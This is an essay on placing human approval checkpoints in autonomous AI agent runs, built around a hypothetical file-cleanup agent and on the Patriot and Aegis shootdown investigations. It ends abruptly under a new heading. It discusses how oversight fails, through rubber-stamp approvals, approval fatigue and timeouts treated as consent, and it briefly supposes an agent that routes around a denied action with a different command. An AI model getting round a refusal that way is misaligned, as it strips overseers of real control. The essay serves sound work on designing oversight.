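# Where to Place Human Approval Checkpoints in Long Runs of Autonomous AI Agents

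## What an approval checkpoint is and where one can sit

An approval checkpoint is a point where an AI agent must stop until a person authorizes the next step. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks using tools such as a terminal, a browser or email. One task can take hundreds of actions, and a few of them (deleting files, making a payment, emailing a customer) can do irreversible damage. Checkpoints are a common way to keep a person in charge of those actions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, tells companies to define in advance which actions need human approval.

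A pause for human approval is easy to build. It is harder to decide where a pause is useful and to tell when approval has become a formality. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, notes that agent frameworks already include a way to pause, but developers usually choose what to pause by intuition. Many don't pause at all. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) found that only 2.78% of workflows on n8n, a platform where people connect language models to other software, put a human between the model's output and the resulting action.

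### One run of 200 actions

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to tidy the company's cloud storage. The agent takes 200 actions. It lists folders and opens files 120 times, moves or renames things 50 times, deletes 25 folders, and changes who can see a folder 5 times. The sequence of actions and their results is the agent's trajectory. This trajectory is long compared with those of systems already in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

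Suppose the agent makes one mistake in the run. At action 61, it compares two folders, "Invoices" and "Invoices_copy", sees that the file names match, and records the second as a duplicate. But an accountant had corrected two years of invoices in the copy and left the original unchanged. At action 143, the agent deletes the copy.

The storage settings determine whether this is a disaster. If deleted folders stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, someone can restore the invoices. If the company has switched the bin off to save money, the deletion is irreversible, meaning nobody can undo its effects with acceptable expense or effort. The command is the same in both cases, so a list of "dangerous commands" isn't enough to identify every irreversible action. In this example, the bin is off.

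### Five places to stop

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common arrangements: approval before an action, review after it, and a halt when a risk signal appears. It helps to split the first by what the approval covers, which gives five positions. A reviewer who stops the agent later usually knows more but can prevent less.

The earliest checkpoint comes before work starts, when the manager can still prevent any mistake. The manager can approve a scope (which folders the agent may touch, and with which tools) or a plan, such as "find duplicates, delete them, sort the rest by year". But nobody knows yet what the agent will find, and approving the plan would not save the invoices, because deleting duplicates is a good plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error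 in a low-level argument, meaning the particular file path or value that the agent passes to a tool. Plan approval works better if the reviewer can edit the plan, as IMDA suggests. A manager who knows the files might add "compare contents, not names". Another improvement is to leave the finance folders out of the scope. If the storage system enforces that limit, it still holds at action 143, even if nobody is watching.

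At the other extreme, the agent stops before every action. A checkpoint before a single action is a permission prompt, usually a dialog that offers approve or deny. The reviewer sees the exact command and can block any step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this impossible by construction for an agent on a long task, which seems too strong, since 200 prompts at 20 seconds each take a little over an hour. The bigger concern is approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny as requests accumulate. After approving 142 harmless prompts, the reviewer may not read the 143rd.

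Prompts for single actions have another weakness that even a tireless reviewer wouldn't fix. Huang and Zhou (2026) note in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* that actions can be safe individually but dangerous together. If the agent moves a payroll file into a folder called "Shared" at action 70 and opens "Shared" to an outside contractor at action 150, both requests look routine. The reviewer would notice the leak only by remembering the first request while reading the second.

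A compromise is to stop only before irreversible actions, which in the example means the 25 deletions and perhaps the 5 changes of access. The reviewer can then prevent permanent losses and consult a record of what the agent has done so far. It is too late to prevent the reorganisation of the folders, but someone can reverse that later. Huang and Zhou describe judging each action by its reversibility and possible damage, then blocking some actions outright, letting low-risk ones through, and sending the rest to a person.

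The sorting is open to dispute, though. Turan chose 125 hard examples of a coding agent's actions and had three simulated reviewers, each an AI model playing a persona, label them. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. People might agree more or less than that, but a company that writes "ask before anything risky" probably still has to decide which actions count as risky. The agent also has to ask before it acts, because asking about a deletion it has already carried out only notifies the reviewer.

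The fourth position has no fixed place in the trajectory. The agent runs freely until a warning sign appears. Sometimes the agent itself asks for review because it is uncertain what the user wants. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes other designs, in which the software that coordinates the agents calls for review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. IMDA gives the example of an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The reviewer can prevent whatever has not yet happened, and knows what the agent has done so far and why the review was called. This approach depends on how well the warning sign separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Some bad actions aren't unusual, such as the deletion of "Invoices_copy", which looks just like the other 24 deletions.

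Air traffic controllers faced this problem earlier. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers simulated incidents from a future system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. Intervening early was hard to justify because there was little evidence of trouble yet, but waiting meant taking over a situation that was already deteriorating, which was hard to do. Software that flagged the exceptions didn't solve this, because it relied on a threshold fixed in advance that was typically too early or too late.

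The last position is after the work but before its results take effect, and it partly avoids the trade-off between knowing and preventing. The agent tidies a copy of the folder structure, or marks folders for deletion without deleting them, and the manager sees the complete outcome while the originals are still intact. Programmers already work this way when a coding agent proposes a set of changes (a pull request) that enter the product only when someone merges them. According to *Guarded Commits* (2026), the agent must not have the credential that performs the merge, or it could merge without approval, and the approval must cover only what the reviewer examined. If a colleague adds a new contract to one of the 25 marked folders on Tuesday, Monday's approval shouldn't cover it.

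Some actions can't wait until the end, however. An agent that needs a reply to an email before it can continue has to send the email during the run. The reviewer also has to check all the work at once, here 25 folders and a new directory tree, when the agent appears to have finished the job.

A company could combine these positions by fixing the scope at the start, holding deletions for review at the end, and using permission prompts only for changes to access.

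### Consent and veto

A second choice is what the system does when no one responds. It can wait until a person approves the action, which is called consent, or act unless a person objects, which is called veto. Both appear in the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level list of ways a person and a machine can share control, which Dekker and Woods reproduce. At level five the machine carries out its suggestion if the supervisor approves, and at level six the supervisor has a limited time to veto before the machine goes ahead.

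In the storage example, a veto could be a message at 5 p.m. that lists the 25 folders and says the agent will delete them at 9 the next morning. If the manager is ill that day, the agent deletes the invoices. If the agent needed consent, the manager's absence would only delay the deletion. Strictly speaking, only consent makes a checkpoint, because under a veto the agent can proceed without anyone's authorization. It is easy to create a veto by accident, for example with an approval prompt that treats ten minutes without an answer as approval. IMDA accordingly recommends refusing the action by default when no supervisor can be reached.

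A person can consent to a proposal without noticing a problem in it. *Management by Consent in Human-Machine Systems* describes an experiment in which 30 pilots flew eight descents, each containing a conflict that arose from an air traffic controller's instruction or from the way the automation implemented it. The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposal through.

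### What a reviewer needs

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without being aware of the situation, does not exercise substantive human control. The same is true of a reviewer who presses an "approve" button in this way. To make a real decision, the reviewer needs four things.

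- Relevant information from a source other than the requester. The agent's request reads "delete Invoices_copy (duplicate)", and a manager who goes by those words is checking the agent's belief against the agent's belief. Opening both folders, or running a program that compares their contents, would settle it. A second person does not automatically help. Olson, writing on cockpit automation, reports that a second crew member who confirms inputs catches relatively few errors, because both pilots share much the same picture of the situation.
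- Enough time to use that information before the answer is due.
- Competence. A manager may look straight at a database backup and see clutter. IMDA makes the same point about people who have agents write their software and cannot judge the code.
- The power to stop the action. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the reviewer's objections as a matter of course. An agent that meets a refusal and reaches the same result with a different command would turn "deny" into another one.

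Sterz and colleagues instead require causal power, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions, and they treat competence and time as things that help or hinder these. The main addition is intentions. The office manager wants the storage bill down by Friday, and each refusal delays that, which creates a motive to approve. The motive remains wherever the checkpoint sits, although a company can give the approval to somebody else. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, add that the makers must have designed and tested the weapon so that trained operators can control it.

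### Telling a decision from a rubber stamp

The four conditions describe the reviewer's situation, and two rates measure whether the review works. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer refuses. A checkpoint is a rubber stamp when the catch rate is hardly higher than the false refusal rate, because the reviewer's decision then has almost nothing to do with whether the request was harmful.

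The approval rate, which is what a log most readily shows, cannot stand in for these. Take 1,000 requests, of which 990 are safe and 10 harmful. The base rate of harm, meaning how common harmful cases are among all those the reviewer sees, is then 1%. Five imaginary reviewers would leave these records, with averages for the two who refuse at random:

| Reviewer | Harmful requests refused (of 10) | Safe requests refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
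| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 1 in 100 at random | 0.1 | 9.9 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Refuses half at random | 5 | 495 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Careful but fallible | 8 | 20 | 97.2% | 80% | 2% |

If 1 in 100 of an agent's actions is bad, a reviewer who rejects only the bad ones has the same approval rate as one who rejects 1 in 100 at random. A reviewer who rejects half of all actions at random looks strict but is still a rubber stamp, and also wastes a good deal of work. IMDA advises companies to track how often people reject or modify an agent's actions, and warns that a low rate "may signal rubber-stamping behaviours". A low rate may also mean that the agent rarely proposes anything bad, and companies can't tell which from the log alone.

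Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate), where z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies it to AI models that oversee other models' recommendations. A rubber stamp has a d′ near zero however often it refuses. The careful reviewer in the table scores about 2.9. An overseer that rejects 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations scores about 2.1, because much of its high catch rate comes from a general tendency to refuse. *Beyond Accuracy* therefore also records whether an overseer that rejects an error names the actual fault.

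Outside an experiment, the catch rate is hard to measure because harmful requests are rare and those that reviewers approve may never be discovered. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests mixing harmless but materially wrong proposals into the reviewer's normal queue and having the system block them before they can have any effect. A useful estimate requires a fair number of these proposals. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 could have a true catch rate from about 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval), and even catching 80 of 100 only narrows that range to between 71% and 87%. If the approvals turn out to be a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states.

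### Why air defence is a useful comparison

Agents with permission prompts are recent, but air defence crews have been authorizing machine recommendations for decades. Some of their worst failures, including the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, led to official investigations. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air defence systems, a type of weapon that at least 89 militaries use, and found that the operator's role had moved from active control to passive supervision as machines took over more tasks. The comparison with agents is limited because a crew that believes a missile is coming may have only seconds to decide, while a manager with a list of folders can usually wait until the next day. Failures caused by bad information are therefore more likely to carry over to agents than failures caused by haste.

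## Investigations of the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. In both cases, people could have stopped the launch. Commanders added an extra stop in response to the first shootdown, and the system fired on the second aircraft when an officer lifted that stop.

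The Army's own inquiries are classified, so the public evidence is uneven. A British summary covers the Tornado shootdown in detail, but much of what is known about the F/A-18 comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's follow-up study. He had also been warning against Patriot's automatic mode since 1992, so he is well informed but not neutral.

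### How a battery labels a track and fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van with a small crew, and it reports to a battalion command centre. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and software labels each track, for example as an aircraft, a tactical ballistic missile (a short-range missile aimed at a point on the ground) or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so may be heading for the battery itself.

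The label depends on how the object flies and whether it answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. A reply is good evidence that the object is friendly, but silence is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only with an operator's consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes the launch, and the operator may have only seconds to do so. In either mode, according to Hawley, an operator can abort a missile in flight.

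Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the US built in the 1970s to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and mistaken labels are more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for an operator to control each engagement. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was impressed and began to rely on the automatic mode.

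### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force Board of Inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. and had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol on its radar display for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at the battery. An identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed.

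The Board found many contributory factors, several of which took effect before the crew had a decision to make. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met those criteria. The Board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

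The battery received no IFF reply for two reasons. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted form of IFF called Mode 4 and an unencrypted one called Mode 1. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, and the Board found no firm evidence that the IFF had answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the system from labeling the Tornado a missile.

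The crew also had little other information because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board considered it likely that a wider picture of the airspace would have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew had about one minute to decide and relied on its training. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognizing false alarms. The crew could have stopped the launch and had some time to do so, but it had hardly any evidence from outside the system. Even the IFF query added less evidence than it seemed to, because the lack of a reply was already one of the reasons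 for the missile symbol. A crew might mistake the symbol and the missing reply for two separate signs of an enemy.

The Board also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. So more time might have been enough, even without better judgement or information. Waiting is risky when the missile may be real, but when an action has no deadline, a compulsory delay can help even if the reviewer learns nothing new, provided the system keeps checking in the meantime.

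### How automatic was the launch?

The sources disagree about whether a person decided to fire. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. US Central Command, which investigated separately, found no negligence and concluded that the crew "fired in perceived self-defense", according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both accounts read as though a person made the decision. But the news site Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, firing unless a human overrode them. According to slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare course (2004), the shootdowns are "believed to be in this mode".

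The word "autonomous" may have caused some of the confusion. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the system was in "autonomous mode", which sounds like automatic firing, but in the British summary "autonomous" means that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters.

The sources also differ on the time available. The British figure is about a minute, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may refer to different intervals, such as the time since the track appeared and the time left once the system was ready to fire, but neither source explains its figure.

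The British account, that the crew decided to fire, probably deserves more weight because the Board had witness statements and was describing this battery, not Patriot batteries in general. Both accounts could be partly right. Hawley describes batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that a battery could fire automatically at ballistic missiles while its crew still authorized shots at other targets.

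Which mode the system was in affects how to read the finding about delay. If the crew had to consent to firing, it could have delayed by doing nothing. In automatic mode, someone would have had to intervene within a minute to stop a system that the Army had taught the crew to trust. The difference may have been small in practice. Hawley considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system" in either mode.

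### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode, but they couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The standby setting, which existed for another purpose, became a kind of checkpoint.

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18s returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad passed near Karbala, where Patriot batteries were protecting advancing US troops. The system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile trajectories, or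 "ghost tracks".

The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the system was already treating a false track as a target, so the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley's reconstruction, the interceptor flew towards the false track, used its own seeker to search for a missile, and found the F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

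The effect of the order depended on a setting that the tactical director either didn't know about or had forgotten:

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorizes it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator halts it |

He intended only to prepare the launchers by bringing them to ready, and in semi-automatic mode a launch would still have required a separate decision. But the system was in automatic mode, so bringing the launchers to ready removed the only thing preventing a launch, and he unknowingly authorized one.

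Other accounts mostly support this sequence. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports that an operator ordered the batteries into "operate" mode and the system engaged automatically a few seconds later. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles, which sounds like a deliberate decision to fire. But the Central Command summary behind that story, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, says that the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and that two missiles were then launched. This wording fits Hawley's account better than the Post's paraphrase does. The summary adds that staff violated procedures for obtaining launch status, but doesn't explain how.

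Standby had prevented firing, but the same control governed both readiness and permission to fire, so nobody could lift it just to get ready. The same thing could happen with an agent. Suppose that after a scare, the office manager pauses the agent by cutting off its access to the company's storage while 25 deletions are waiting in a queue. The next morning the manager restores access, intending only to review the queue, and the agent carries out all 25 deletions.

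A safer design would separate the two steps and show on the screen what pressing the button will do. The Army later made a similar change. According to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), standby was "not a good solution", and developers added a feature called Weapon Safe. With this feature, launchers no longer had to be on standby to prevent an automatic launch, and operators had to consent explicitly to each engagement.

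### Agreement between people looking at the same error

Others shared the tactical director's belief that the F/A-18 was a missile. The Washington Post reports that one battery identified it as a missile and told the command center, which agreed. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also identified it as a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. According to Central Command, these reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

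If the false track came from radars interfering with each other while following the same aircraft, the two reports may have had a common cause. A second battery would then have been quite likely to agree with the first, so its agreement would be weaker evidence than an independent report. More useful evidence came from an E-3 early warning aircraft, which, according to CNA, was tracking the two jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot also tracked the jets but held them as unknown, and nobody connected its tracks with the E-3's.

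CNA says that the operator had not been monitoring the available information, including the friendly identification, and did not examine the track information before giving the order. CNA and Hawley differ on what the track was, so it is hard to say what examining it would have revealed. CNA writes that the system mislabelled the aircraft itself, in which case the E-3's report would have directly contradicted the label. According to Hawley, the track did not correspond to a real object, so it would have had no friendly identification, though an attentive operator might have noticed two friendly jets close by.

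### The proposed reprimand

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and called the board's reasoning "an obvious example of hindsight bias". People who know that the target was a Navy jet can pick out the signs of one, but the tactical director saw them among signs of a missile, and two batteries were telling him that the missile was real. Hawley added that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

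This objection seems right about the period after launch, when a man who had not meant to fire would have had to realise a missile was in the air, change his mind about the threat, and abort. It is less convincing about the period before launch because, as CNA points out, the operator issued the order without examining the track, and that check doesn't require hindsight. Still, CNA attributes the wider failure to watch and compare tracks to training and doctrine that didn't emphasise these tasks, which is closer to Hawley's view than to the board's. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

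A reprimand also would not have fixed the control, because another officer with the same launchers on standby and the same understanding of "ready" could still have given the same order.

### Decision leverage points

Hawley uses the term "decision leverage points" for places in an automated process where operators can influence what the system does next. His main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it had few of them. Operators could mostly just let the system fight or stop it from fighting, with little ability to make smaller interventions, such as disputing one label while leaving the rest of the defence running.

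His breakdown of an engagement shows where people could contribute. The radar detects and labels an object, and operators can add outside information about what it is and whose it is. The next steps are to judge whether it is hostile and a valid target under the rules, and then to decide whether to fire. After launch, the only option left is to abort. Standby let commanders influence the last part of this sequence, but the mistake in both shootdowns was in the label. A person who accepts the label and then pauses before firing is likely to fire anyway, because the label is the reason for firing.

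It is useful to ask of any checkpoint what the person could learn or change there that would alter the outcome. In the storage example, a permission prompt before the deletion comes long after the agent has mislabelled "Invoices_copy" as a duplicate. To correct that label, the person would need a way to see how the agent compared the folders and to make it compare them again. The Army moved in this direction after 2003, and Hawley reports that it now teaches trainees to query the system to check its labels.

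CNA goes further and criticises debates about autonomous weapons for concentrating on the moment when someone pulls the trigger. In the F/A-18 case it finds earlier opportunities for human control, when the people making the decisions weren't facing an incoming missile. These include the decisions to put Patriots in the Karbala area at all and not to set up corridors for aircraft returning to base.

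### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

One reason to distrust the label is that coalition aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for every enemy ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that in the 30 days of the campaign Patriot engaged 9 such missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

Suppose that the software correctly flags all 9 missiles and also mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile in 1 of every 10,000 sorties. That is an assumed rate, but it sounds like a good one. Over 41,000 sorties it produces about 4 false alarms. A crew that sees a missile symbol is then looking at one of about 13 alarms, of which 4 are friendly aircraft. If *f* is the rate of false alarms per sortie, the share of alarms that are false is 41,000*f* / (41,000*f* + 9), which gives:

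| False alarm rate | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 sorties | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 sorties | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 sorties | 0.4 | 4% |

Software that is right about 99.99% of friendly flights can therefore still be wrong in nearly a third of its alarms. The same software would deserve much more trust in the kind of war its designers had in mind. With 500 incoming missiles and only 500 friendly sorties, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 0.05 false alarms beside 500 real ones, and holding fire to double-check would probably lead to more deaths than it prevented. The Defense Science Board makes much the same point without the numbers. It says the "largely automatic" operating protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this campaign.

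The calculation is rough because many sorties never came near a Patriot, while others passed several. The Board counts about 60 Patriot fire units and puts the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even an error rate far below 1 in 10,000 per observation could have led to a shootdown. The number of real threats is also debatable. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews chose not to fire at another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land. Including those six raises the number of real missiles to 15 and lowers the share of false alarms from 31% to about 21%.

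US units made 11 engagements, 2 of them (18%) against friendly aircraft. That figure leaves out any false alarms on which crews held fire, and there seem to have been some, so it isn't the share of alarms that were false. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery and described operators seeing friendly aircraft labelled as missiles and incoming missiles that did not exist. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery. *Machine Failing* adds that such lock-ons were frequent enough for pilots to fear flying near Patriots.

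If those reports are right, the crews must have rejected at least some false alarms rather than approving every one. Nobody can calculate their catch rate from the public record, because it doesn't include the number of alarms they rejected. Two shootdowns out of 4 false alarms would mean a catch rate of 50%, and two out of 40 would mean 95%.

### What the investigators wanted to change

The simplest proposal was to check each aircraft's IFF transponder again after take-off. Ground staff had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the Board's findings recommended that a control authority also query every aircraft once it was airborne and confirm the reply. He also wanted the cockpit warning to work for every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence notes that procedures already existed for flying with a failed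 IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew about the failure.

Checking an aircraft's IFF after take-off gives the task to a controller who has time to ask again, rather than a Patriot crew with a minute to decide. It also replaces a judgement about whether an object looks hostile with a question that has a clear answer. If the check had found the Tornado's fault, the crew could have followed the procedure for a broken IFF, although the Board thought the instructions for this were misleading, so they would have needed fixing too. However, the check catches only transponders that are dead at that moment. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in general, as it had in many training exercises, so a successful reply after take-off would not guarantee one on the way home. The check also would not have removed the false missile track in the F/A-18 case.

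Keeping aircraft and Patriots apart might have prevented both losses. The British Board thought the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the batteries were and the likely arcs of their missiles. The Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors, and CNA lists their absence among the missed opportunities in the F/A-18 case. Corridors resemble the limit that keeps an agent out of the finance folders, but they protect aircraft only if battery crews know of them and hold fire there.

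The Defense Science Board's main recommendation for Patriot itself was more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. That makes sense for a campaign with 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. But the Board also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none caused damage or deaths. A stop that prevented both shootdowns but delayed the response to one real missile could have done more harm than good, depending on where that missile landed.

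After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific approval from its own controllers for every engagement. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such approval, and that the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. No more missiles came during the war, so the arrangement was never tested.

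The Army Research Laboratory focused more on what operators could do with the control they had. Its study began in 2004, when Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence center, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Patriot Vigilance project, as it became known, blamed lapses in vigilance less than its name suggests. Hawley's 2007 report traces the failures to designers who automated what they could and left operators to handle the rest without testing whether they could. Earlier tests had shown that the software mislabelled tracks, but crews were never properly told. The crews also relied too much on the automation, a tendency known as automation bias that has also been found in laboratory experiments.

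The project recommended redesigning the operators' roles and the chain of command so that soldiers, not the system, made the final decision to fire. Its other recommendation was to develop real expertise, which Armed Forces Journal distinguishes from ordinary training. Patriot crews had practised fixed drills until they performed them well, but an expert would also know when a track looks wrong and what to ask the system about it. This expertise takes years to develop, and the Army tended to rotate people out of the job before they had developed it.

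*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced operators would have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left very little time or information for overriding the system. This is more persuasive for the Tornado than for the F/A-18. The Tornado's transponder was silent and the battery had poor links to anyone with better information, so an expert crew could have done little except wait. In the F/A-18 case, a friendly identification was available, and an officer who knew the system well would have understood what "ready" meant in automatic mode. Expertise also costs more than a software change such as Weapon Safe, which addresses that misunderstanding even for a novice.

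The reforms had mixed results. The Army tried out a larger command post for firing decisions, to replace the two people in a van, and software meant to fix the faults of 2003. Hawley reports that friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the operational test, but the test unit's training had fallen short, so it is hard to judge the new design. The Army gave units more training equipment but largely kept its methods of instruction. A decade later, Hawley was still seeing similar incidents in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not been trained for.

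## Investigations of two naval shootdowns, 1988 and 2024

The evidence on Iran Air Flight 655 is fuller than the public record of the Patriot cases, which leaves much of what the crews saw and did unclear. On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down the airliner over the Persian Gulf with about 290 people on board. The ship's computers kept a second-by-second recording of its radar tracks. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the recording with the crew's testimony and found that they did not match. His report and his superiors' comments on it make up the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

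In December 2024 another cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired on two US Navy jets over the Red Sea. Both ships used Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track targets and control missiles. Each captain decided to fire at a threat that did not exist, an attacking fighter in 1988 and cruise missiles in 2024.

### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

When Flight 655 took off, Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. The airliner came from Bandar Abbas, an airport also used by Iran's air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. US commanders had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The flight left 27 minutes late and climbed normally inside its air corridor.

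| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | On board Vincennes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:17 | 47 | just after take-off | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | A military IFF code appears and the crew hears "F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells the admiral in command that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire |
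| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | Reports of falling altitude begin late in this minute |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Two missiles leave the ship |

The F-14 label came from a mix-up over which aircraft had answered an IFF query. The identification supervisor's console could query a chosen patch of sky. He pointed it at the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The patch did not move with the aircraft, so the console was then querying the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have replied. The code in the reply matched one that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and the supervisor announced an F-14.

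Aegis never attached that code to the airliner. It recorded only a Mode III reply, which both civilian and military aircraft can send. Another team member, the tactical information coordinator, queried the aircraft again and also got only Mode III. Even so, an operator labeled the track "F-14" on one of the ship's large displays, where others could mistake one man's misreading for an identification by Aegis.

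The altitude error came later. The recording shows the aircraft climbing steadily, but in the last half-minute before the captain decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator reported that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had confused altitude with distance, or had called out only the distance, which was falling, and that others took it for altitude. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is sure of an attack unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit. Both explanations could be true, and neither can be tested now.

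Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had reached their conclusion independently. If each of the four misread altitudes 5% of the time, for example, four independent readings would all be wrong once in 160,000 cases. If three of them were repeating the first, all four would be wrong in 5% of cases.

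### Two approvals based on one account

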